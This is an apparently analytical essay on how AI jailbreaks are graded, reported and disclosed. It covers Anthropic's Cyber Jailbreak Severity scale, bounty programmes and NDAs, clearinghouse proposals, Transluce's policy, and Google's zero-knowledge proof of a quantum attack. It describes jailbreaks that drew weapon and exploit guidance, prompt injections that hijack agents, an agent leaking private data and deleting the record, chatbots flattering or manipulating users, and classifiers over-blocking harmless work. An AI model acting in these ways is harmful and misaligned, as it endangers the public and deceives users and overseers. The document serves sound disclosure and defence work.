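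Using competitors as a baseline also means that every developer could excuse its own failures by pointing to somebody else's. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 cheaply, for instance. If a jailbroken Grok counts as an available tool, then xAI's weak safeguards make a jailbreak of Fable 5 look less severe. That is correct from the attacker's point of view, since he will use whichever model is easiest to break, but it is a poor guide to what each developer should repair.

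### The new classifier and its false alarms

Anthropic considered the behaviour in the Amazon report borderline and unlikely to be dangerous, but still trained a classifier to block it. The classifier stops that specific technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still provide some information in a very small fraction of cases, though not in enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

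This arrangement is odd for this technique, because Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses the request, the new classifier does almost nothing to stop the attacker. It does keep Fable 5 from responding, which may have been what the government needed to see.

Anthropic says that the new classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. The false-alarm rate matters because attacks are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 uses the technique. With the same 99% block rate, the classifier would block about 100 benign requests for every attack it caught if it wrongly flagged 1% of the other requests, but only about one if it wrongly flagged 0.01%.

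Even before the change, Fable 5 had a wider "safety margin" than any earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. This happened to Resilient Cyber's writer, who asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks and was switched to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber says that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not claim that it had. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which ordered the shutdown while the old safeguards were in place. If CAISI thought those safeguards were that strong, the case for the order looks weaker, but only Anthropic has reported CAISI's opinion.

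### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

Anthropic outlined four criteria for judging jailbreaks when it announced Fable 5's return, and published a fuller draft within days. SecurityBrief UK reported on it on July 3. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, critical. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and it covers only cybersecurity. The scorer rates a jailbreak on four axes:

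1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners and other public models. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if many of the outputs are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
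2. Breadth is how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
3. Ease of weaponisation is how little work and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack. The scorer assumes that the attacker already has the recipe.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the recipe. A public technique receives the full score.

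The scorer adds up the four scores and reads the provisional level from a table. Anthropic allows the scorer to raise that level but never to lower it. Reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software. A jailbreak might also go up a level if nobody can block it soon or if it becomes much worse when combined with other open findings.

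Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the expected harm. The expected harm from a jailbreak is roughly the harm from each use times the number of uses, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit" and says that each level is several times more serious than the last, but doesn't give a figure. If the factor were five, one CJS-4 jailbreak would be as serious as 125 at CJS-1. Published statistics should therefore give the number of jailbreaks at each level, because an average would hide the few most serious ones.

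Anthropic illustrates the effect of the baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in some versions of Log4j, a widely used piece of Java software. The flaw let attackers run almost any code on an affected system, and IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* gives its CVSS score as 10, the maximum. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find the flaw. Two of its scenarios are set in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found Log4Shell then, so the jailbreak is severe. In the third, the model does the same thing today, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

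The CVSS score is still 10 because it rates the flaw in Log4j, which remains dangerous on any unpatched system. CJS rates what the jailbreak adds to what other tools can already do. A CJS level therefore means little without a date and a list of the tools compared, and it can quickly go out of date as new models appear. The level could also rise if other developers strengthened their safeguards so that their models no longer did the task, because an old jailbreak of Fable 5 would then add more than before.

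### Why publication raises the score

On the discoverability axis, a technique scores 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The same technique gets the full score if the reporter posts it online. Publishing a jailbreak therefore makes it more severe under this scale, even though the model and the prompt are unchanged.

This is a reasonable description of risk, because a prompt that many criminals can copy is more dangerous than one a researcher keeps private. It also fits disclosure by measurement, because a researcher can publish a CJS level without releasing the jailbreak. The level may still help attackers, since learning that a broad, powerful and easily used jailbreak exists gives them more reason to look for it.

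But giving confidential techniques a zero assumes that nobody else will find them, and two teams independently found the model-stealing attack on OpenAI. The draft gives the full score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Asking a model to fix the flaws in some code could meet both descriptions. For such a technique, how easy it is to find should count for more than whether the reporter keeps it confidential.

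The rule could also mean that a researcher who keeps a finding quiet gets a slower repair than one who posts it, because Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how it responds to new jailbreaks. Vendors could avoid this by giving each jailbreak two levels, one for its current severity and one for its severity if the recipe leaked. They would use the higher level to decide how urgent the repair is, and the difference between the two would show how much the severity depends on keeping the recipe secret.

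Publishing what a jailbreak found can have the opposite effect. Once everyone knew about Log4Shell, a jailbreak that could find it was worth nothing.

### Comparison with CVSS and the CNAS axes

Anthropic explicitly modelled its scale on CVSS, which Resilient Cyber warns has a mixed record. For years, US federal agencies used CVSS base scores to set patching deadlines. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has since replaced that approach with a decision framework that considers more of the circumstances. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The base score leaves out whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether they can reach the affected system.

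Software teams now often get the likelihood of an attack from a separate source, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. CJS instead combines likelihood and severity in a single level, with discoverability and ease of weaponisation representing likelihood. That makes it more complete than a basic CVSS score but harder to interpret, because a powerful secret jailbreak and a weaker public one could get the same level. None of its four axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak. Anthropic does mention active use when it promises to begin work at once on the most severe class, but its example is a jailbreak already causing devastating damage to power grids or banking systems, when much of the harm would already be done.

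Resilient Cyber also argues that the scale should reflect where a model is deployed, because a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is a smaller problem than a jailbroken agent with access to production systems. Deployment matters for prompt injection, where the danger depends on what the deployed system can reach, but it matters less for the misuse that CJS is meant to grade. Someone who wants help attacking a hospital can use an ordinary account, whether or not the hospital runs the model.

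In an analysis published on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed four axes that overlap considerably with Anthropic's.

| What the scorer asks | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks: from material already available to severe harms otherwise out of reach |
| How widely does it work? | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality: one prompt, many in one domain, or several domains |
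| Who can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion: from one sophisticated team to a prompt published openly |
| How much work remains? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| Does it work on long tasks? | No separate axis | Depth: one exchange, a longer conversation, or extended work by an agent |

Depth is a useful addition because an attacker who wants a model to carry out a whole intrusion needs a jailbreak that works on agentic tasks, and AISI needed days rather than hours to make its Fable 5 jailbreak do that. CNAS's diffusion axis is also more useful than discoverability for decisions about disclosure, because it distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a prompt. However, CNAS does not explain how to combine its four judgements into an overall level, so two officials could agree on every axis and still disagree about what to do.

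### Developers grading their own flaws

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other developers to join the work, but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models. A company that advertises how well its safeguards withstand outside testers has a reason to call a successful jailbreak minor. Developers also use different rubrics, often unpublished, so a finding that one company rates as top severity may be of little interest to another.

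The rule that nobody may lower the provisional level gives some protection, but not at the first step, where a capability gain of zero ends the scoring before the other axes count. The developer chooses the models for comparison, the number of attempts and how much help each model gets, and any of these choices could determine whether the gain is scored as zero or one. In June, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and its results imply that the Amazon technique would be rated at or near CJS-0.

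The exploit that Fable 5 wrote for the Amazon researchers illustrates the room for judgement. In the document that introduced the scale, Anthropic also listed what its classifiers should block. The list puts finding a vulnerability in a low-risk category if other models can already do so, but developing exploits is in a high-risk category with no such exception. Anthropic had nevertheless described the behaviour in the Amazon report as routine defensive work. That description may be fair, since a small demonstration is far from a finished weapon, but a government official could reasonably conclude the opposite from the same list.

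Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics, so habitually undergrading its flaws would harm the company.

CNAS wants two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), to take in reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on models from across the industry, and assess their severity. Officials would then choose a proportionate response, from asking for a patch to limiting access to users with verified identities or, at the extreme, shutting off public access. They could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

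If such a process had existed in June, someone other than Anthropic could have tested the Amazon technique on GPT-5.5 before the order went out, which is a strong argument for it. The proposal's provision letting the two agencies authorise public disclosure is harder to defend, because CNAS sets no deadline comparable to CERT/CC's and the government was a party to the dispute over Fable 5. The government's assessment would have needed checking as much as Anthropic's.

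Another approach leaves graders less to decide. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) introduces a severity scale for AI agents in which a program reads a log of the agent's actions and grades the worst one. At the top level, for instance, an agent sends private content to an outside address and then deletes the record. On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, one defence with an attack success rate of zero still let through an action on something the agent was not supposed to touch. A panel of leading models gave grades close to the program's but tended to miss harm that built up over several steps. The researchers released their code, prompts and logs, so anyone can recompute the grades.

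This method could not replace CJS, because a log records what an agent did but not whether the attacker could have done it another way. However, if developers decided in advance which models to test and how many attempts each gets, an outside tester with access to the jailbreak could also repeat the comparison with other tools.

Resilient Cyber favors moving the whole scale to a body that the developers do not control, preferably OWASP. OWASP is a nonprofit that maintains widely used lists of security risks and is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that project, so he is not neutral. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also represented among the founding members, but so are NIST and the NSA.

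Developers have kept control of the work so far. Ferreira (2026) reported on November 10, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Those criteria closely resemble three of the CJS axes. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and their grades would be easier to compare if they all adopted the rating. However, developers would still be grading themselves unless the Forum gave the scoring to someone else. In late November, Anthropic's page still described CJS as an early draft.

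## Where researchers can report a jailbreak

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful responses, including clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, which was redacted. He received only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

Barton-Cooper had used the address xAI provides for reporting jailbreaks. In a security contact file valid until June 2026, xAI directed ordinary security bugs to a bounty programme and jailbreaks to its AI safety team's inbox. It explained how to write a good bug report and offered up to $20,000 for a critical one, but for jailbreaks it gave only the address. The company, now called SpaceXAI, had the same arrangement in August 2026. He could rerun his prompt to see whether it still worked, but he could not find out whether a fix was coming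 or agree on a publication date.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that plaintiffs could use a developer's own records of its models' risks to show negligence. This is speculation in xAI's case, since an understaffed inbox would also leave reports unanswered. Ignoring a report is also poor protection against a lawsuit, because the email still exists and the sender can testify that nobody answered it.

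### Which developers accept jailbreaks

When Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared frontier developers in August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. The three main programmes differ most in what the finder may publish.

| Programme | What it accepts | Who can take part | Top reward | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $35,000 | That the programme exists and that they took part |
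| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biology challenge | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $50,000 | No findings, under the April 2026 terms |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone, without an NDA | None | Their findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |

As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives participants free access to the company's latest model, with the live classifiers, and a set of harmful biology questions. Anthropic scores the answers with an internal rubric and pays on a sliding scale at its sole discretion.

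OpenAI challenged participants to find one prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned that contest into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want bounties to run all year instead of for a month or two. Both companies now run year-round bounties for biology, but only for the people they accept.

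Anthropic announced the cyber programme in July, along with its draft severity scale. Participants may also report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to the shutdown of Fable 5, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled cyber reports well. That is plausible, but cybersecurity also has a long tradition of publishing and many more people who can use a disclosure to protect themselves.

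A researcher outside these programmes has few options. Anthropic's public security bounty excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. It is unclear whether the bounty's safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, covers someone who writes to that address.

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. It excludes jailbreaks but accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent if they work at least 50% of the time. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which worked about half the time, would have been a borderline case. The threshold makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attacker who sends the same malicious email to 10,000 people needs only a 1% success rate to hijack about 100 agents.

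*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate Google reward programme for AI in October 2025. The programme pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data, but excludes jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google asks people to report jailbreaks through its products instead, with details of the model and the context. It says a reward programme is not the right format for problems with a model's content, because the programme's main purpose is to encourage researchers to report security and abuse issues directly to the company. It has also said that fixing content problems takes long-term work across several disciplines.

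Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found that a user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it offensive or unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. Google also has a form for reporting content that is illegal in the user's country, but does not guarantee that it will act on a report. Neither option has a place to describe a method that works on many questions. Google's reasons may justify not paying for jailbreaks, but they do not explain why it has no form for reporting them.

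According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Meta also excludes jailbreaks and other problems with model content from its disclosure programme. Piao and colleagues found that Meta's policy has listed behaviour that "cannot consistently be reproduced" as a reason for exclusion.

When OpenAI launched its security bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety issues because they were not discrete bugs that could be directly fixed. It now pays $50,000 for one kind of model safety issue, though ordinary security flaws can still earn much more. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI increased its security rewards in November and pays extra for high-quality reports. OpenAI wants a reliable proof of concept because it isolates the bug, shows when someone can exploit it and demonstrates the impact. The jailbreak bounties also require a working attack,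 so researchers who disclose by measurement must still give that attack to the vendor.

Other companies also pay for jailbreaks. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its weights or architecture. At those rates, the model-stealing attack on OpenAI would earn at least 15 times as much as a jailbreak.

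### The study of 264 vendors

Most AI vendors are not frontier developers, and Piao and colleagues provide the best picture of how these other vendors handle reports. They took vendors from the market-research company Gartner's product lists for nine AI categories, then searched for each vendor's reporting policy in its security contact file, on the main bounty platforms and on the web. They found 168 policies and coded in detail the 48 that mentioned AI flaws. Two researchers separately coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely, with a reliability score of 0.82.

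For 96 vendors (36%), the researchers could find no way to report any vulnerability, not even a contact email. A quarter of these vendors published some security information, and two may have closed down. Data science and machine-learning platforms were the most likely to lack a reporting channel; 68% had none, compared with 8% of companies that provide models.

This figure understates how hard it is to report a jailbreak, because a vendor counts as having a channel even if it accepts only ordinary bugs. Three of the 264 vendors, about 1%, explicitly accepted jailbreak reports. More may do so in practice, since a vendor can accept a report its policy does not mention. The coding company Cursor, for example, fixed a prompt-injection flaw although its policy did not mention AI. The study's data also end in August 2025, before OpenAI's public safety bounty and Anthropic's cyber programme began.

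Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and with papers from four leading security conferences. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about them. The policies and papers focused more on technical attacks. Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs crafted to fool a model) featured prominently in the policies of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft but accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

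Policies also tended to lag behind research. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor said it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was shorter for prompt injection. One company, Asana, said in 2020 that it would consider prompt injection reports, more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

The mismatch with incidents does not show that vendors have the wrong priorities. The database relies on news reports and public submissions, so it contains many embarrassing chatbot answers and few flaws that a vendor quietly fixed. A jailbreak reported under an NDA would probably not appear in it.

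### How an NDA can suppress the measurement

Researchers could still publish measurements under an NDA that covered only the prompt, but the biology bounties restrict much more. Participants in Anthropic's programme may not disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without its consent, nor any information about the models tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under its NDA. This covers success rates and even the fact that a jailbreak exists, because both are findings.

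If a participant broke a model in 12 hours and the vendor blocked the attack a month later, the participant could not publish either length of time under terms like these, or even say that the attack had worked. Someone who searched for 200 hours and found nothing could not report that either, even though the result would reflect well on the vendor. Neither agreement appears to have an end date. By contrast, Anthropic aims to publish details of the bugs it finds in other organisations' software after 30 or 45 days.

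Anthropic, however, may publish whatever participants submit, for as long as it likes. The figures it has published from its bounties, including the 1,736 hours of testing, are among the most detailed any developer has released. But the company chooses which results to emphasise, and its public summary of that work didn't mention that outside experts had succeeded against an earlier version of the system. A bounty participant who thought a summary was misleading would need Anthropic's permission to correct it with their own results.

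NDAs can also distort the measurement by deterring testers. Reactions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty on the technology forum Hacker News were largely critical, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and one user with relevant interests thought an NDA was a lot to ask. Katie Moussouris has questioned why anyone would sign one to tell an organisation about its own faults, especially when they may not be paid. If a bounty finds no universal jailbreak, the result covers only people willing to sign an NDA, while criminals can attack the model without signing one.

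The agreements may also stop researchers from reporting a jailbreak to other vendors whose models are vulnerable to it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unclear whether a participant may report the same attack to a second company. The published terms make no exception for governments. If the Amazon researchers had found their Fable 5 technique in a bounty with these terms, they might have had to ask Anthropic before telling officials. Anthropic has favoured wider sharing. Its *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process for developers to tell each other about significant risks, and its security bounty expressly lets researchers report similar flaws to other organisations.

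Vendors have serious reasons for secrecy. Close variants of a blocked prompt may still work, so describing a "resolved" jailbreak can still be dangerous. Participants learn details of the classifiers and see questions chosen because their answers could help someone make a biological weapon. Anyone who knew the questions could also tune an attack to those few questions, and the test would no longer show whether a jailbreak is universal. Vendors may be more willing to share such material, or to let outsiders test unreleased systems, if they know the information will stay private.

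Vendors could also object to the measurements themselves. A reported time to jailbreak misleads readers if the participant does not mention that the attack was already public, and it can help attackers choose the weakest model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that NDAs address a real danger, but think current NDAs protect the companies' reputations more than the public.

These arguments are strong for prompts, answers, test questions and classifier details, but much weaker for a statement that a universal jailbreak existed, took a certain number of hours to find and no longer works. A vendor worried about misleading figures could require participants to state the number of attempts, the general subject of the questions and what counted as success, and could also publish a reply.

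### Publishing at a high level after a fix

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would change the NDAs to keep prompts and outputs secret but let researchers publish high-level findings after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also tell governments and any other developer whose models the jailbreak affects.

The proposal does not define "high level", which could mean a measurement or the general class of attack. Naming the class reveals little about some jailbreaks, such as role-play attacks, which are widely known. But a skilled attacker might be able to rebuild a new jailbreak from a single sentence about the idea. A sensible default would be to let researchers disclose the measurement in every case, and the class of attack only when the vendor or an independent expert agrees that it would not reveal the method.

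The time limit matters most when there is no fix, because without a limit a vendor could keep a finding secret by never fixing the flaw. When the period ends, the researcher would announce a jailbreak that still works, which gives attackers a reason to look for it. But users and governments would otherwise go on trusting safeguards that the vendor knows have failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not say how long the period should be, though they mention the few months that used to be normal in software.

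The longer-term proposal is for an independent clearinghouse to take over much of the work. It would verify researchers' identities, accept their reports year-round, and grade each jailbreak on a common rubric with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would pay the finder a bounty funded by the developers, help them publish, and release statistics on the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long repairs took.

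This plan resembles CNAS's, but an independent organisation would run it instead of two government agencies. That seems better for publication, since the government may be a party to a dispute, as it was over Fable 5. The clearinghouse would have its own conflict of interest if developers paid for it. Gleave also has an interest in the plan, because FAR.AI already tests models for developers and governments and could win work from such a body. A central store of working jailbreaks would also be an obvious target for theft.

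The statistics would be valuable but easy to misread. A model with 40 reported jailbreaks may be worse defended than one with five, or it may have had ten times as many people testing it. The counts would be comparable only if the clearinghouse also recorded how much effort went into finding the jailbreaks, including searches that found nothing. Time to repair is less affected by this problem, and it would have shown how long reported jailbreaks in xAI's models went unrepaired, which a success rate can't measure.

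Some sharing has begun without a clearinghouse. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement for its members to exchange information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to disclose how much they use the agreement.

### Flaw reports, safe harbour and FLARE-AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) had made a broader proposal, calling for a standard report for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect researchers legally, and shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone affected.

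Researchers who report jailbreaks particularly need legal protection because developers' usage policies forbid seeking harmful outputs, so reporting a jailbreak usually means admitting to a violation. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that do not. But a clause may not protect these researchers if the programme excludes jailbreaks. Vendors could fix this cheaply by extending safe harbour to good-faith reports of any safety flaw, whether or not they pay for them.

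If a standard report required every finder to give the model version, the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success, a vendor or clearinghouse could compare reports without asking each finder what a "90% success rate" meant. The finder could submit the prompts privately and publish the rest.

FLARE-AI puts part of this plan into practice. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released it in July 2026. Its reports can enter CERT/CC's process, so a researcher in Barton-Cooper's position now has another place to report a flaw when a developer does not answer. If CERT/CC applied its usual 45-day limit, it could publish a note that describes the flaw but omits the prompt, and no vendor could delay the note indefinitely. But CERT/CC cannot make a developer fix the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI as early-stage and dependent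 on developers' willingness to engage with it.

### British guidance for vendors

More reports will not help if a vendor cannot process them, as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the UK AI Security Institute stressed in September 2025. Their guidance, *From bugs to bypasses*, is about applying software disclosure practices to what they call safeguard bypasses, and covers both paid bounties and unpaid disclosure programmes. According to Professional Security, it draws partly on the institute's experience of judging an earlier Gray Swan contest.

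The two agencies advise a developer to look for and deal with weaknesses itself before inviting outsiders. It should then define the scope so that participants know what success looks like, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each a unique ID. They warn that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

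This advice lends some support to private bounties, which limit the number of reports a company has to read. xAI would have met much of the standard by sending Barton-Cooper just a tracking number and a reply from a person.

The agencies left several questions to further research, including how to judge severity without knowing where a model is deployed, how to handle attacks that transfer between models, and how public a programme should be. Anthropic's severity scale and the clearinghouse proposal later offered answers to the first two. There is still little agreement on how public a programme should be, and even Anthropic's own biology and cyber programmes differ on this.

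### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

A tester can also set its own rules for publication. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that took effect in August 2026. Transluce wrote it to be consistent with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Under requirement 5.4 of the standard, evaluators must publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find.

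Transluce treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if it is reproducible, is widely agreed to be undesirable, could soon be used by malicious people to do concrete harm, and has a specific, feasible fix. This definition covers ordinary security bugs and a small minority of safeguard failures, including universal jailbreaks and severe weaknesses in cybersecurity or biology. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the flaw. It may also warn other developers whose models may share it.

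Most problems with a model's behaviour fall into a second category, behavioural flaws, such as flattering users, manipulating them or handling a mental health crisis badly. Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer any notice of these flaws. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether publicity would help people choose safer products without helping attackers much.

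The distinction is useful because secrecy doesn't protect users from a chatbot that encourages delusions. There is no attacker to keep the details from, and users who hear about the problem can stop relying on the product. Carlini's rule also supports disclosure here, because it calls for earlier publication when a flaw is hard to patch.

Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but its definition requires a specific fix, and a universal jailbreak may not have one. If Transluce reclassified an unfixable jailbreak as a behavioural flaw, the 60-day limit would no longer apply to the kind of flaw the developer has least reason to want published. An exception for hazardous information makes publishing less dangerous by letting Transluce withhold details that would mainly help malicious people and give the developer a fuller account than the public. Transluce could therefore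 treat every universal jailbreak as a security vulnerability and publish only the measurement after 60 days.

Transluce also handles the conflict between helping developers and protecting a test better than MLCommons does. It tries to give developers representative, reproducible examples of each flaw, but may withhold some attack prompts so it can later check whether they fixed the general problem or only blocked the examples.

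Two other exceptions depend on the developer. Transluce may withhold advance notice from a company that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour, or that has a record of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a reason to adopt such a policy, although the users of a company that refuses would bear some of the risk. Transluce may also sign an NDA to get privileged access to a model, in which case it promises only to follow the spirit of its policy as far as the agreement allows. The policy does not commit Transluce to telling readers when an NDA has kept a finding out of a published evaluation.

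## Two cryptography disclosures of 2026: one with a proof, one without figures

Two disclosures in 2026 concerned flaws in cryptography rather than AI systems, but they show the two extremes of withholding a method. In March, Google gave exact figures for a new attack, along with a cryptographic proof that it had the method. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they published no algorithm, figures or method.

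Cryptography is a good place to test ways of proving a flaw exists without revealing it, because anyone can check whether a calculation is right, while people disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. A method that fails in cryptography is unlikely to work for jailbreaks.

### Google's estimate for breaking elliptic curves

Elliptic-curve cryptography helps protect web traffic, encrypted messages and most cryptocurrencies. A user picks a secret number *k*, the private key, and computes the public key by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself *k* times. No ordinary computer should be able to work back from the public key to *k*. A large enough quantum computer could do so with Shor's 1994 algorithm, but nobody has built one. Defenders therefore want to know how large the machine would have to be and how quickly it would find a key.

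The difficulty of breaking elliptic curve cryptography with a quantum computer depends largely on how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates the attack needs. Logical qubits are error-corrected units of quantum memory, each made of hundreds of physical qubits. Toffoli gates are operations that account for most of the running time. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reported two circuits, or sequences of quantum operations, for breaking the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 and 70 million. Earlier designs kept only one of the two numbers low. The most compact needed about 1,100 qubits but more than 100 billion gates, and the fastest needed about 200 million gates but over twice as many qubits.

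The team estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough, nearly a 20-fold reduction. A machine that had done half the work in advance could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect the money first.

Google withheld the circuits, although the same team had published in full its methods for attacking RSA, an older cipher. Craig Gidney, who designed the new circuits, describes the decision in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). He had found the improvement about a year earlier and meant to publish it, but others objected that some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace vulnerable cryptography in time. He puts the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within years at between 10% and 50%. The proof was a compromise,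 and he admits he needed little persuading because he had always wanted to publish one.

Babbush and colleagues argue that the resources an attack requires should be public, since people who overestimate them will put off replacing their cryptography. They justify withholding the circuits by citing the practice of delaying publication when a software or hardware flaw is hard to fix, which CERT/CC also allows. They needed the proof because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, so an unsupported estimate could itself do damage. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said the team had engaged with the US government and urged other researchers to use the same approach.

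### What the zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. Google's statement was that it had a circuit of a given size that correctly adds points on the curve for nearly all inputs. Point addition is the most expensive part of Shor's algorithm, and an ordinary computer can simulate this kind of circuit and check the answers. The proof works as follows:

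1. Google publishes a checking program, which takes a circuit as its secret input.
2. The program computes a hash of the circuit, a short fingerprint that becomes public and commits Google to that exact circuit.
3. The program uses the circuit itself to generate 9,024 pseudo-random test inputs. Google cannot pick easy tests, because any change to the circuit changes them all.
4. The program simulates the circuit on each input and counts the qubits and gates. It stops with an error if any answer is wrong or the circuit is too large.
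5. A tool called a zero-knowledge virtual machine turns the record of this run into a short proof that the program finished without an error. The proof does not reveal the circuit.
6. Anyone can verify the proof on their own computer.

If the circuit were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, the chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99^9,024, or about 2^−130. The standard is this strict so that a cheat couldn't succeed by repeatedly making trivial changes to a bad circuit to get new sets of tests. The 198,000 attempts in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty supported a much weaker conclusion because many were variations on the same idea, whereas these tests behave like independent random draws.

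Google then calculates the cost of the full attack from the cost of one addition. Handling the key 16 bits at a time takes 28 additions, each of which also has to look up values in a table:

total Toffoli gates = 28 × (gates per addition + 3 × 2^16)

The proof covers circuits of at most 2.7 million and 2.1 million gates. These bounds give totals of about 81 million and 64 million gates, within the published limits of 90 million and 70 million.

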